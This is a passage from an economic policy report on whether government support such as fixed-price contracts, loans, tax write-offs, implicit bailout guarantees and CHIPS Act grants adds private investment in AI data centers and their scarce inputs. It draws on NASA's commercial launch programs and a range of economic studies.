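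|---|---|---|
| Original, 2010 | $3,977 million | $1,695 million |
| Revised, 2011 | $1,383 million | $443 million |

According to NASA's original estimate, the agency would have spent 13 times as much as SpaceX. NASA cut that estimate by almost two-thirds after its staff visited the company and corrected the inputs. They learned, for example, that Falcon 9 reused more of an earlier rocket and used more off-the-shelf hardware than they had assumed.

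The revised figures aren't fully comparable either. The $1,383 million includes a fee, program support and a reserve for unexpected costs, all of which NASA left out of the $443 million. Without them, the usual approach would cost about $900 million, twice as much as the commercial one. That is still a large saving, but it depends on NASA's assumptions that a fixed-price project would have stable requirements, lean management and no government oversight. NASA didn't analyze in detail why SpaceX's actual costs were so low. The company credited its small workforce and limited use of subcontractors.

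#### Prices and private customers

Advertised launch prices fell sharply. *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (Jones, 2018) puts the cost of reaching low orbit at $54,500 per kilogram on the Shuttle and $2,720 on Falcon 9. The Shuttle is a high-cost baseline because it also carried astronauts.

NASA has gained much less from this. It paid SpaceX an average of $106 million per launch, according to Space Explored's *SpaceX's market dominance has failed to save NASA money* (2025). That was about half of what it had paid United Launch Alliance, the joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, but slightly more than the $103 million average of the 1990s. According to a report quoted in *Reusable rockets are here, so why is NASA paying more*, NASA's launch prices rose 2.82% a year faster than inflation from 1996 to 2024, and the trend did not change after SpaceX entered the market.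 At that rate, prices more than doubled after inflation.

One reason is weak competition. Space Explored reports that by 2025, SpaceX had for several years been the only company able to bid for many NASA launches. A company with no rival can keep most of the savings from a cheaper rocket. NASA also pays extra for scheduling priority and closer checks.

SpaceX did attract private customers. Its Dragon capsule has flown nearly as many private missions as government ones, according to *As NASA increasingly relies on commercial space, there are some troubling signs*, and its Falcon 9 rocket launches commercial satellites. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, told NASA's historians that without the agency the company would probably be "limping instead of running." Her account suggests that NASA's money helped SpaceX grow faster but may not have been necessary for its survival.

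#### Failures under fixed payments

Rocketplane Kistler couldn't raise enough private money to continue, so NASA ended its agreement after 14 months. NASA had paid only $32 million because the company had missed the remaining milestones. It used the money left over to bring in Orbital Sciences, whose spacecraft reached the space station in 2013.

Boeing had far more money and experience than SpaceX, but its Starliner capsule fell seven years behind schedule. The fixed price protected NASA's budget and left Boeing with losses of more than $2 billion, but it did not keep Starliner on schedule. NASA could still fly astronauts on American spacecraft because it had also paid SpaceX.

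Fixed-price deals don't always save money. A study in the *Journal of Spacecraft and Rockets* found that NASA's commercial partnerships weren't necessarily more cost-effective than building spacecraft in-house, Gizmodo reported.

### Would the same approach speed up AI data centers?

Government orders made the most difference when there were few private buyers and costs fell quickly as companies gained experience. Competition and fixed prices also helped, but not in every case. The table compares these conditions with those for AI data centers in 2026.

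| Condition | Earlier cases | AI data centers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few private buyers | True of chips and large computers, only partly true of rockets | Private buyers dominate |
| Costs fall quickly with experience | Clearest for chips | True of AI chips, but private orders already provide the experience |
| Fixed price | Central to NASA's programs | Private leases can put similar pressure on builders |
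| Several suppliers | Two or more for many chips, often only one for NASA launches | Many builders, but few suppliers of leading AI chips |

The biggest difference between AI data centers and these earlier technologies is private demand. In 1968, the government accounted for 37% of purchases in the chip market. To match even that share alongside the hyperscalers' $800 billion of capital spending in 2026, it would have to spend about $470 billion a year, ten times the Pentagon's request for AI infrastructure.

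Private demand also affects where the government's chips come from. In 1962, companies made chips specially for Apollo because nobody else wanted them. Memory is scarce in 2026, so a large federal order would mostly take AI chips away from private customers.

#### How much an order can lower costs

Many manufacturers' costs follow a learning curve, falling by a roughly constant percentage each time their total past output doubles. If that percentage is L, an order changes the cost of the next unit as follows:

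**New cost ÷ old cost = (1 − L)^d**

d is the number of times the order doubles total past output. Suppose L is 25%, a figure chosen only for illustration. The table compares an order for a new kind of chip with one for as much compute as the whole Abilene campus, measured in H100-equivalents. It uses the world's installed total at the end of 2025 as a rough measure of past output.

| | New kind of chip | AI chips |
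|---|---|---|
| Total before the order | 1,000 | 20 million |
| Government order | 200,000 | 1 million |
| Doublings | 7.7 | 0.07 |
| Fall in unit cost | 89% | 2% |

The government's order for the new chip would cost a tiny fraction of what its order for AI chips would, but it would lower the unit cost far more. The order for AI chips would probably lower their unit cost by less than 2%, because companies have installed many more of them since 2025 and the order might replace private purchases.

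#### Prices and suppliers

NASA's fixed payments encouraged companies to finish, because NASA paid the full amount only if they did. Private customers in AI already use similar terms, as OpenAI does in its Ohio leases. The government would gain little by offering the same terms unless it wanted a site that private tenants didn't.

Government buying could do more to strengthen competition. IBM was the only main computer maker for the SAGE air-defense system, but MIT licensed core memory to several of IBM's competitors. The company that programmed SAGE trained more than 10,000 people, and 6,000 of them had moved to other employers by 1963. The government could likewise help Nvidia's smaller rivals by requiring some of its AI computers to use their chips. This might eventually lower prices, but in the short term many of those chips would need the same scarce memory as Nvidia's.

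New nuclear reactors fit the conditions better than AI data centers. Private companies have been reluctant to order large reactors, and builders could learn by repeating the same design. The planned federal loan for Westinghouse reactor parts could therefore help the way Minuteman orders helped chipmakers. But all the reactors would use one company's design, so there would be less competition than there was among chipmakers. Reactors also take years to build, so builders would have much less time to learn from one before starting the next.

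## Who pays if the boom fails: implicit guarantees and bailouts

A government can make data centers cheaper to finance without buying, lending or promising anything. If lenders expect it to rescue AI companies in a crisis, they see less risk and charge less interest. Economists call this expected rescue an implicit guarantee. It isn't written into any law or contract, so its cost doesn't appear in the federal budget unless a rescue happens.

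The best-known examples of implicit guarantees are Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that bought American home loans. The government did not guarantee their debt, but investors expected a rescue and lent to them at lower interest rates than to similar companies. In September 2008, the government took control of both, and the Treasury eventually put in about $190 billion.

### How an expected rescue lowers the interest rate

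On average, a lender breaks even on a one-year loan at this interest rate:

**i = (1 + d) ÷ (1 − p × g × (1 − q)) − 1**

p, g and d are the probability of default, the loss given default and the government's borrowing rate, as in the formula for federal loans. q is the chance that the government would cover the lender's loss.

Suppose a data center developer has a 10% chance of default, the lender would lose 40% of the debt in a default, and the government borrows at 4%. The table applies the resulting rates to a $32.8 billion loan, which is 80% of the cost of a one-gigawatt campus.

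| Expected chance of rescue | Interest rate | Interest per year | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | $2,733 million | 0 |
| 10% | 7.9% | $2,586 million | $147 million |
| 25% | 7.2% | $2,367 million | $366 million |
| 50% | 6.1% | $2,008 million | $725 million |

A 50% chance of rescue would save this developer about twice as much as a federal loan like Southern's. With the same yearly payment, it could also borrow about 15% more over 15 years. Lenders would therefore fund some campuses they would otherwise have turned down, and more would get built than we would expect from the official subsidies alone. Taxpayers' expected loss would be about $700 million a year for this one campus.

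An expected rescue is worth even more on loans for chips, because lenders can lose more when their collateral loses value quickly. If outdated chips meant that the lender would lose 80% of the debt instead of 40%, a 50% chance of rescue would lower the interest rate by 4.7 percentage points instead of 2.2. In the blog post *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, Feeley (2026) points out that private lenders are relying on such collateral and predicts that Washington will end up with the risk, though this prediction is speculative.

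Lenders who expect a rescue also have less reason to check whether a campus will find paying customers. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take bigger risks when someone else will bear part of the loss. It can lead companies to build computing capacity sooner, but also to build campuses that nobody needs.

### What OpenAI asked for in 2025

In a letter dated October 27, 2025, OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked the White House science office for several kinds of help. The public argument about an AI bailout began the next month.

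| Help | Who would receive it |
|---|---|
| Wider tax credit for chip factories | Data centers, AI server production, suppliers to chip factories, makers of grid equipment |
| Grants, cost sharing, loans and loan guarantees | Manufacturers, especially where China distorts the market |
| Federal loans and grants for transmission | Builders of power lines |
| Government stockpile | Producers of copper, aluminum, rare earths and chip materials |

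The tax credit would have helped OpenAI's own data centers, but the company did not ask for loan guarantees for them in this letter. In an earlier, vaguer letter in March, it had suggested tax credits, loans and other support for companies building AI infrastructure.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, went further in an interview on November 5 and suggested that the government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would let companies finance the chips in data centers. The interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, and she answered, "Exactly." The Office of Senator Warren (2026) quoted this exchange in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Friar later said the word "backstop" had "muddied the point."

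Altman responded on November 6 that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that there would be no federal bailout of AI.

Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, was not satisfied. In a November 18 letter to Sacks, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she wrote that OpenAI had sought loan guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act that could "prop up its risky investments in commercial data centers." Her claim goes further than the October letter, in which Lehane named that law as a way to fund manufacturers. Cheaper transformers would help OpenAI's campuses, but funding the manufacturers would not commit the government to repaying the campuses' lenders.

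Warren made a stronger point when she wrote to Altman in January 2026 that he had rejected guarantees for OpenAI's data centers but not for the industry as a whole, and that OpenAI would benefit from industry-wide support. She also estimated that OpenAI's projected revenue could fall up to $300 billion short of the roughly $1.4 trillion it had committed to spend over eight years.

That estimate is rough. It leaves out the $90 billion in revenue that OpenAI expected in 2026 and 2027, but it assumes that OpenAI could spend all its later revenue on these commitments and none on staff or other costs. The letter also cites a report that OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centers for it. If OpenAI couldn't pay, much of the loss would therefore fall on companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave and on their lenders.

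OpenAI asked in writing for a tax credit, which would pay data center owners whether or not they later failed. Friar suggested a guarantee, which would pay lenders only if the borrower failed. Altman rejected the idea the next day.

### Easier rules for data center bonds

The government has since made one kind of private financing easier. Some owners put a data center into a separate company, which sells bonds and repays them from what the data center earns after running costs. After the 2008 crisis, regulators required companies that sell asset-backed securities, such as bonds backed by pools of home loans, to keep some of the risk. On July 29, 2026, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) agreed that these data center bonds fall outside that rule.

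The staff were answering the law firm Latham & Watkins, which had argued that a home loan turns into cash and disappears as the borrower repays it, while a data center still exists after its owner has repaid the bonds. In *SEC Exempts Data-Center Bonds From Key Securitization Rules*, Trapanick and Carpenter (2026) reported that some disclosure rules no longer apply either, but that bonds based on data center mortgages must still comply. According to Stan (2026), in *Data centre securitisation*, the staff's letter has no legal force, but companies had been following the rules as a precaution.

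The direct effect is probably small. Companies sold $15.5 billion of asset-backed data center bonds in 2025, less than 4% of what the five hyperscalers spent on capital projects that year. Latham also says that owners already keep substantial risk because they need to do so for a good credit rating. The law firm Dechert warns that bonds are more likely to remain under the rules if they depend mainly on long leases and leave little for a manager to do. These could include bonds backed by an AI campus with a single tenant for 20 years.

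Dechert found the staff's six-day response time more striking than the content of the reply, and reads it as a sign that data center financing is a priority for them. The exemption lets owners pass more risk to bond buyers without putting public money at risk. But if insurers and pension funds end up holding many of these bonds, a future government may find it harder to let the borrowers fail.

### Public stakes and the rescue of Nvidia's chief executive

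President Trump has also considered giving the public a share in AI companies. In June 2026, he told reporters that making people partners in the AI revolution "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, also favors partial public ownership.

Unlike federal loans, a public stake would give taxpayers a share of the profits if a company succeeded. But the government would lose money if the company failed, so lenders might think a rescue more likely. Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, objects from the right that public stakes would concentrate even more power in Washington.

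In November 2026, Trump called for Nvidia to bring back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive over a personal scandal that raised national security concerns. The board had refused to take Huang back, but after Trump's call it reinstated him on November 23. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) quotes Trump as saying, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." Nvidia's shares opened 33% higher that day, still about 31% below their October peak. Officials cited economic concerns, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*.

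Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) reports that some saw this as the first government bailout of the AI industry. "Bailout" is too strong a word, because there is no sign that the government gave Nvidia money or guaranteed its debts. Lenders could still reasonably conclude that Trump would try to help if a major AI company got into trouble. That expectation matters for other companies too, because Nvidia's guarantee supports OpenAI's Ohio campus.

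### Would the government really pay?

Critics on both the left and the right expect a government rescue. In *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) urge Democrats to refuse to bail out the industry. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer wants policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for a bailout. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer called the permitting bill a bailout while it was still before Congress. On the right, Horowitz (2026), in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, compares the situation to the bank bailouts of 2008 and 2009 and blames Republicans for leading the way.

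Opposition from both sides makes a rescue less likely, but that opposition may not last through a crash. In September 2008, the House voted down a $700 billion bank rescue. Share prices plunged, and the House passed a revised version four days after the first vote.

A rescue would be hard to arrange without Congress, because since 2010 the Federal Reserve has been able to make emergency loans only to solvent borrowers and only through programs open to many of them. The administration can also reply that no guarantee exists, but Sacks's statement does not bind a future president or Congress, and Fannie Mae's lenders got their money back without a formal guarantee.

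Sacks also argued that the country has several leading AI developers, so others would take the place of one that failed. This is a good argument against rescuing a single company. A new owner would have good reason to keep the failed company's data centers running. Electricity is only about 7% of the cost of owning and running the computers, so they would be worth running even if they earned only 10% of that total cost. But if the whole industry were short of money, there might be few buyers.

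Another reply is that the largest companies pay for most of their construction with their own cash. They still do, but their borrowing is no longer small. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 figure. That equals a little under 40% of their expected capital spending. The Bank warned on November 26 that AI financing was making the global financial system more vulnerable.

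The Bank of England also put the hyperscalers' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). That is about five years of capital spending at the 2026 rate. The total overstates the immediate danger, because many of the payments are spread over years and some guarantees may never cost anything. Microsoft and Alphabet could probably absorb large losses, but OpenAI, CoreWeave and some data center developers have far fewer financial resources.

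Lenders don't yet seem to expect the government to rescue these weaker companies. They charge CoreWeave much higher interest rates than they charge ordinary power projects, and OpenAI's Ohio campus needed a guarantee from Nvidia. Lenders who were confident of a rescue would have had less need for the higher rates or the guarantee. Any effect on construction so far is therefore probably small, but it is uncertain because there doesn't seem to be a published estimate of how much an expected rescue has lowered AI companies' interest rates.

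### What a crash would do to AI progress

In the late 1990s, telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable for internet traffic that was slow to arrive. One of them, Global Crossing, went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. Less than two years later, a Singaporean company bought about 61% of it for $250 million. New owners could sell capacity cheaply because they had paid little for the cable, which later helped online video and cloud computing grow. But telecom investment roughly halved within three years of its peak, and many equipment makers never fully recovered.

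AI data centers would leave less behind, because about two-thirds of the cost of a campus goes to computers that soon become outdated, while cable lasts for decades. The rest pays for buildings and power equipment that last much longer than the computers. A working grid connection might be the most valuable thing a new owner gets, since most sites wait longer for power than for anything else.

How long a crash would delay new compute depends mainly on how far investment falls and for how long. The table assumes that the world's stock of AI compute would normally double every year. It shows what happens if additions fall to half the normal amount, or to zero, for two years before the stock starts doubling again. It ignores chips that wear out.

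| Time after the crash begins | No crash | Additions halve | Additions stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 year | 200 | 150 | 100 |
| 2 years | 400 | 250 | 100 |
| 3 years | 800 | 500 | 200 |

The world ends up about eight months behind if additions halve and two years behind if they stop. The recovery could take longer if memory makers canceled new factories.

A crash might set back the most advanced AI models less, because their developers could buy or rent computers from failed competitors. If the crash halved additions to the world's compute and a surviving company's share of the total rose from 10% to 20%, the company would have 30 units after one year, compared with 20 without the crash. But it would need enough cash to pay for the extra computers, and a company that depends on new investors might not have it.

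A rescue could protect lenders while letting the failed companies' shareholders lose everything. Investment would probably fall less than without a rescue, and surviving companies could still take over the chips. But lenders would then expect the same protection in the next boom.

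## Does public support add private investment or replace it?

A loan, a tax break or an expected rescue makes a data center cheaper to build, but companies don't always build more as a result. Economists say that public support "crowds in" private investment when it leads companies to invest more of their own money. It "crowds out" private investment when it pays for what companies would have built anyway or makes other companies' projects more expensive.

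### How public money affects private money

The government can bring in private money by taking a risk that private lenders refuse, as it probably did with its loan to restart the Palisades reactor.

Public support might also signal to lenders that a project is sound. A bank that can't judge a new reactor design may lend once the Energy Department's engineers have checked it. And public money can remove a bottleneck, for example by helping an electrical transformer factory expand.

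When a government borrows money to lend, it competes with other borrowers, which can raise interest rates and crowd out private investment. This effect is probably tiny here because the federal power loans are much smaller than the hyperscalers' own borrowing.

Two other kinds of crowding out matter more. Some public money goes to companies that would have built anyway, as Southern Company probably would have. Support can also raise the price of scarce equipment and workers. If a supported campus gets a turbine that another campus would have used, which is called displacement, the country gains nothing.

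### What a subsidy does when supply is tight

The effect of a subsidy depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of supply, eS, is the percentage by which sellers increase output when the price rises 1%. The elasticity of demand, eD, is the percentage by which buyers increase purchases when the price falls 1%.

Suppose the government pays a small share s of the price, and sellers respond by raising their price by p percent. Buyers then pay about s − p percent less. Sellers offer eS × p percent more, and buyers want eD × (s − p) percent more. These two amounts have to match, so p equals s × eD ÷ (eS + eD), and:

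**Rise in output = s × eS × eD ÷ (eS + eD)**

The table shows the result of a 10% subsidy when eD is 1. The last row shows a different policy, in which new factories add 10% to what the industry can supply at any given price.

| | Supply responds weakly (eS = 0.2) | Supply responds strongly (eS = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in output from the subsidy | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Rise in sellers' price | 8.3% | 3.3% |
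| Public cost per extra $1 of equipment, at the old price | About $6.60 | About $1.65 |
| Rise in output from 10% more capacity | 8.3% | 3.3% |

When supply is tight, most of the subsidy goes to sellers through higher prices, and new factories add about five times as much output as the subsidy does. When supply can expand easily, the subsidy adds more output than new factories do, because existing makers cut back as the new ones enter.

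The result of this calculation is the same whether the government pays the buyer or the seller. A 10% subsidy on every turbine would mostly raise turbine makers' profits, even if the government called it support for manufacturing. To add many turbines, the government would have to pay for capacity that the makers would not have built otherwise.

#### Turbines, transformers, memory and chips

There don't seem to be published estimates of these elasticities for 2026, so the next table uses rough guesses for how much supply could respond within two years, based mainly on the waits the International Energy Agency reported in April 2026. It again assumes a 10% subsidy and an eD of 1.

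| Input | Evidence of scarcity | Guess for eS | Rise in output | Rise in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | Wait of about 5 years | 0.1 | 0.9% | 9.1% |
| High-bandwidth memory | Shortage until at least late 2027 | 0.2 | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| Advanced chips | Packaging limited supply in 2025 | 0.3 | 2.3% | 7.7% |
| Transformers | Wait of 2–3 years | 0.5 | 3.3% | 6.7% |

Turbines are the clearest case. The gas plant planned for OpenAI's Ohio campus would cost about $3.6 billion per gigawatt, more than double what such plants typically cost a few years ago. Builders will pay this because a gigawatt of data center costs more than ten times as much as the power plant. If buyers still face a five-year wait at prices like these, a subsidy that slightly increases their budgets won't bring many more turbines by 2028. It will mostly lengthen the waiting list wherever manufacturers ration turbines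 that way instead of by price.

Supply responds more over a longer period because companies have time to build factories, but building them can take longer than companies plan. Micron, which makes memory chips, has delayed the opening of its first factory in Clay, New York, from 2028 to the third quarter of 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the leading AI chips, broke ground on its first Arizona factory in April 2021 and began large-volume production there in late 2024.

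#### Why comparing helped and unhelped companies can mislead

Many studies measure a subsidy's effect by comparing companies that got it with companies that didn't. Displacement can make this comparison overstate how much investment the subsidy adds. Suppose only half of the buyers get a 10% subsidy. They buy more, which raises the price, so the other half buy less.

| | eS = 0.2 | eS = 2 |
|---|---|---|
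| Helped buyers | +5.8% | +8.3% |
| Other buyers | −4.2% | −1.7% |
| All buyers | +0.8% | +3.3% |
| Share of the helped buyers' gain lost by others | 71% | 20% |

The gap between the two groups is ten percentage points in both cases, but the total gain is four times as large in the second. Measuring only the gap would not reveal this difference.

### Research grants and defense spending

Some of the best evidence on public grants comes from the Energy Department's program for small companies with new energy technologies. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would win, because a separate office decided that number. Companies just above and just below the cutoff should therefore be similar, and Howell (2014) compared them in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*.

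A first-stage grant of $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and its chance of earning any revenue from 52% to 63%. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, found that winners had about 19% more employees than they would have had without the grant.

The second-stage grants were for up to $1 million, but Howell found no significant effect on employment or revenue. For these grants, she simply compared winners with losers, which should have overstated the effect. Many of the most promising companies had already found private money and didn't apply.

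Howell also tested whether winning a grant signaled a company's quality to investors. She found that an applicant's rank did not predict its later success, so investors had little reason to treat a win as proof of quality. In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Howell concludes that the grants helped because companies used the money to build and test prototypes. This is a small piece of evidence against the idea that a White House endorsement brings in lenders, because an endorsement provides no money for testing.

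Few data center companies resemble these small firms. Developers of new reactors or cooling systems come closest. Howell writes in *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, her NBER summary of this research, that the awards seem to crowd out private investment among larger companies that win many of them. That result is more relevant to hyperscalers.

Public research money can attract private money on a much larger scale. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) covers 26 industries in developed countries over 23 years, along with individual French companies. Governments may give more research money to industries that are already growing, which would make the money look more effective than it is. To avoid this bias, the study uses changes in national defense budgets, which rise and fall for military and political reasons and affect aerospace much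 more than textiles.

One study found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to spend 5 to 6% more of their own money on research. In the US aerospace industry, $3.0 billion of public spending on defense research in 2002 led to about $1.9 billion of private research spending.

The economists suggest that public money increased private investment by paying for shared costs such as laboratories, by producing knowledge that other companies could use, or by easing a shortage of finance. If the number of engineers had been fixed, public projects would only have taken them from private ones.

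Data centers provide little of this shared benefit, because two companies can't use the same chip at the same time the way many companies can use the same discovery. The finding is therefore more relevant to public research on better chips or grid equipment than to public support for a data center campus.

### Tax write-offs

Before the 2025 tax law, Congress had twice temporarily let companies deduct equipment costs sooner. *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior* (Zwick and Mahon, 2017) used tax returns from more than 120,000 companies to measure the effect. It compared industries that buy long-lived equipment, such as heavy machinery, with industries that buy short-lived equipment, such as computers. Companies normally wait longer to deduct the cost of long-lived equipment, so they gain more from deducting it sooner.

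The policy raised investment in eligible equipment by 10.4% between 2001 and 2004 and by 16.9% between 2008 and 2010. Investment in buildings, which mostly didn't qualify, showed no clear change, so it is less likely that some other event caused the increase.

Some companies responded much more than others:

- Small companies responded 95% more than big ones.
- Companies with little cash responded about 2.6 times as strongly as those with plenty.
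- Companies whose losses meant they would get the benefit only in later years did not respond.

The 2025 write-off for data centers works in almost the same way, but the results don't carry over well because an early write-off matters least for equipment like computers. In Zwick and Mahon's example, deducting half the price of a computer immediately is worth 2% of that price. The full write-off in the 2025 law is worth about 2.6%. Using the guess of 0.3 for advanced chips, a saving of that size raises purchases by only about 0.6%, even if every buyer in the world gets it.

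The results also suggest that the companies behind most data centers will respond weakly, because hyperscalers are among the world's biggest companies and unprofitable AI developers have to wait for the benefit. But hyperscalers have less spare cash than they used to, so they may respond more in 2026 than large companies did in the 2000s.

Zwick and Mahon's method may also miss displacement. They note that it compares companies with different exposure to the policy, so it doesn't capture price changes that affect all of them. This gap is serious for data centers because higher prices for chips and memory could absorb much of the benefit.

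### Loan guarantees

The US Small Business Administration (SBA) guarantees bank loans to companies that can't get reasonable credit elsewhere. It normally covers up to 85% of a loan of $150,000 or less, and up to 75% of a larger one. Bachas, Kim and Yannelis (2019), in *Loan Guarantees and Credit Supply*, found an unusually large number of loans just under the $150,000 limit. This cluster disappeared in 2009 and 2010, when the SBA temporarily guaranteed 90% of loans both above and below the limit, which is strong evidence that the difference in guarantee rates had caused it.

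The economists estimate that making the guarantee more generous by 1% of the loan amount leads banks to lend about $19,000 more per loan, a large increase for loans of around $150,000. They directly observed banks choosing loan sizes that qualified for the better guarantee, but the $19,000 figure also depends on a model of how banks behave.

A small business with no other source of credit is very different from Microsoft. The closest match among data center companies is a young developer without a strong tenant, or the owner of a power plant with an untested design. The estimate is hard to apply even to them, because most SBA loans had an interest rate cap that limited what banks could charge for risk. Private lenders can charge a risky data center company more, so they may already lend to it without a guarantee.

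In *The Effects of Small-Firm Credit Guarantees during Recessions*, Wang and a coauthor used the size limits on a British program introduced during the Great Recession to study its effects. Eligible companies borrowed more and employed more people, but the program had no apparent effect on their investment in fixed assets such as buildings and machinery. The economists think the guarantees helped companies keep skilled workers, whom they can't offer a bank as collateral.

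A data center consists almost entirely of fixed assets, and it usually comes with a lease that banks will lend against. A government loan guarantee may therefore make less difference to a data center than to a company whose main asset is its staff. A guarantee would help more if lenders began to worry about how quickly chips lose value.

### The CHIPS Act

The closest comparison to data center support is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which offered $39 billion to companies that build chip factories in the United States. Like data centers, these factories are huge, expensive and owned by a few large companies, and they need many of the same construction workers.

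By January 2025, the Commerce Department had awarded up to $30.7 billion under the CHIPS Act to 19 companies for 40 projects. It is too early to say how much chipmaking capacity the law added, so economists have mainly studied its effect on jobs.

*Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025) compared counties that already had chip facilities with other counties that had high-tech industries. It also compared counties that had chip factories with counties whose facilities only did other chip work. Both comparisons suggest that the act added 15,000 to 16,000 jobs in the chip industry, an increase of about 12% in the affected counties. Hiring picked up in mid-2021, when the Senate passed an earlier version of the bill.

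In a comment published with the paper, the Harvard economist Gabriel Chodorow-Reich doubts that the act caused all of this growth. The increase was over by the end of 2022, but the government didn't announce its first awards until late 2024. The growth also coincided with a worldwide chip shortage, and chip employment in Germany rose at about the same time, at least after adjusting for changes in how German officials classify factories.

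Comparing counties with and without chip factories does little to show whether public support added private investment or replaced it, because the counties without factories had almost no chip jobs to begin with. Companies may have expanded because of the chip shortage and chosen the United States because of the promised subsidies.

#### What happened in Arizona

Wu and Liu, in *Where the CHIPS Fall*, studied Maricopa County, Arizona, where TSMC and Intel have committed about $300 billion through the 2030s. They compared it with a weighted mix of similar counties. On average since construction began, the county had about 9,700 more construction jobs and 7,100 more jobs at suppliers than expected. They found no measurable increase in chipmaking jobs, while TSMC was hiring and Intel was cutting staff.

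By 2025, federal grants came to about $550,000 per added job, or nearly $1 million including tax credits. Earlier studies of stimulus spending found $22,000 to $125,000 per job. But this comparison isn't a fair test of the law's main aim, because a chip factory employs few people for its cost and the study covers less than a quarter of the planned investment.

The county also shows some signs of crowding out. Consumer prices and house prices there rose four to five percentage points more than expected, although Wu and Liu caution that the pandemic may explain part of the difference.

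Skilled workers were also scarce. In 2023, TSMC delayed its first Arizona factory because it couldn't find enough people who knew how to install the equipment. Subsidizing several chip factories at once doesn't create more of these workers. If data centers and chip factories hire the same electricians, support for one can delay the other.

#### Did the money decide whether companies built?

Some companies seem to have waited for the subsidies. The Congressional Research Service reports that TSMC cited uncertainty about its award as one reason for delaying its second Arizona factory. GlobalFoundries held back its plans to build a factory in New York until Congress passed the law, according to local media.

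This suggests that the money mattered to them, but also shows how a promised subsidy can slow construction. A company that expects help next year has a reason to wait, especially if it fears that starting early will make the help look unnecessary.

However, TSMC and Micron have raised their planned investments so much that their awards now cover less than 4% of the cost. A grant that small is unlikely to decide whether a company builds a factory. The 35% tax credit could, but only for projects that start construction before December 31, 2026. Some companies will probably rush to start before the deadline, which would make the credit look more effective than it is.

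The CHIPS Act is an example of public support for private investment, and it could also help data centers by eventually increasing the supply of the scarce memory chips that subsidized campuses use. About 20% of the award money went to advanced memory. If Micron's New York factory opens in 2030, it will be too late to ease the current shortage, but it could ease the next one.

### Which tools are most likely to add investment

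Public support is more likely to add investment when it increases the supply of a scarce input than when it offers cheaper financing to companies that can already borrow. Every study that compared companies by their access to financing found stronger effects among those with less access. Hyperscalers and large utilities have little trouble borrowing, and when equipment is scarce, much of any extra money they get goes toward higher equipment prices.

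The most promising tools therefore include loans and purchase commitments for new transformer and turbine factories. Rules that let data centers use spare grid capacity also increase the supply of a scarce input, and they cost the government little. Loans for risky power projects could also add investment, as long as the projects don't take equipment that others would have used. The least promising tools are the immediate write-off for computers, state sales-tax exemptions and loans like Southern's.

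The strongest evidence against this ranking comes from the Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that helps finance American exports. Congress effectively stopped most of its lending from 2015 to 2019. *EXIM's Exit* (Matray, Müller and colleagues, 2025) found that each $1 of lost financing reduced exports by about $4.50. Companies that had relied on the bank also cut investment and jobs. If private lenders had been ready to replace the bank, the shutdown should have done little harm. Cheap public money may therefore matter even in a country with well-developed banks.

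Applied to data centers, this argument is that companies may be able to borrow today but not on the scale they plan for 2027. Some already need help, as OpenAI did when Nvidia guaranteed its Ohio leases. More money for buyers could also persuade turbine and memory makers that demand will last, leading them to build factories they would otherwise consider too risky.

The other half of the ranking is open to objection too. Makers of scarce equipment already charge high prices and can borrow easily, so public money might also pay for factories they would have built anyway.

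These arguments narrow the conclusion but don't overturn it. Matray and colleagues found the largest effects among exporters that had trouble getting finance, which fits the other studies. That finding supports lending to weaker data center companies much more than lending to hyperscalers. Their result also comes from a period when exporters could generally buy the equipment they needed, whereas in 2026 a data center company with a new loan still has to wait for a turbine.

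The objection about equipment makers is harder to answer. A cheap loan probably wouldn't change a turbine maker's plans much, because its main worry is that demand will collapse after it expands. This happened in the early 2000s, when a boom in gas plants ended and left turbine makers with too much capacity. A government purchase order that stands even if the AI boom ends would reduce that risk. Private buyers could offer the same protection, but few want to pay for turbines or transformers they may not need, so public money is least likely to replace private money when it funds these orders.

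## Estimating how much compute government help has added

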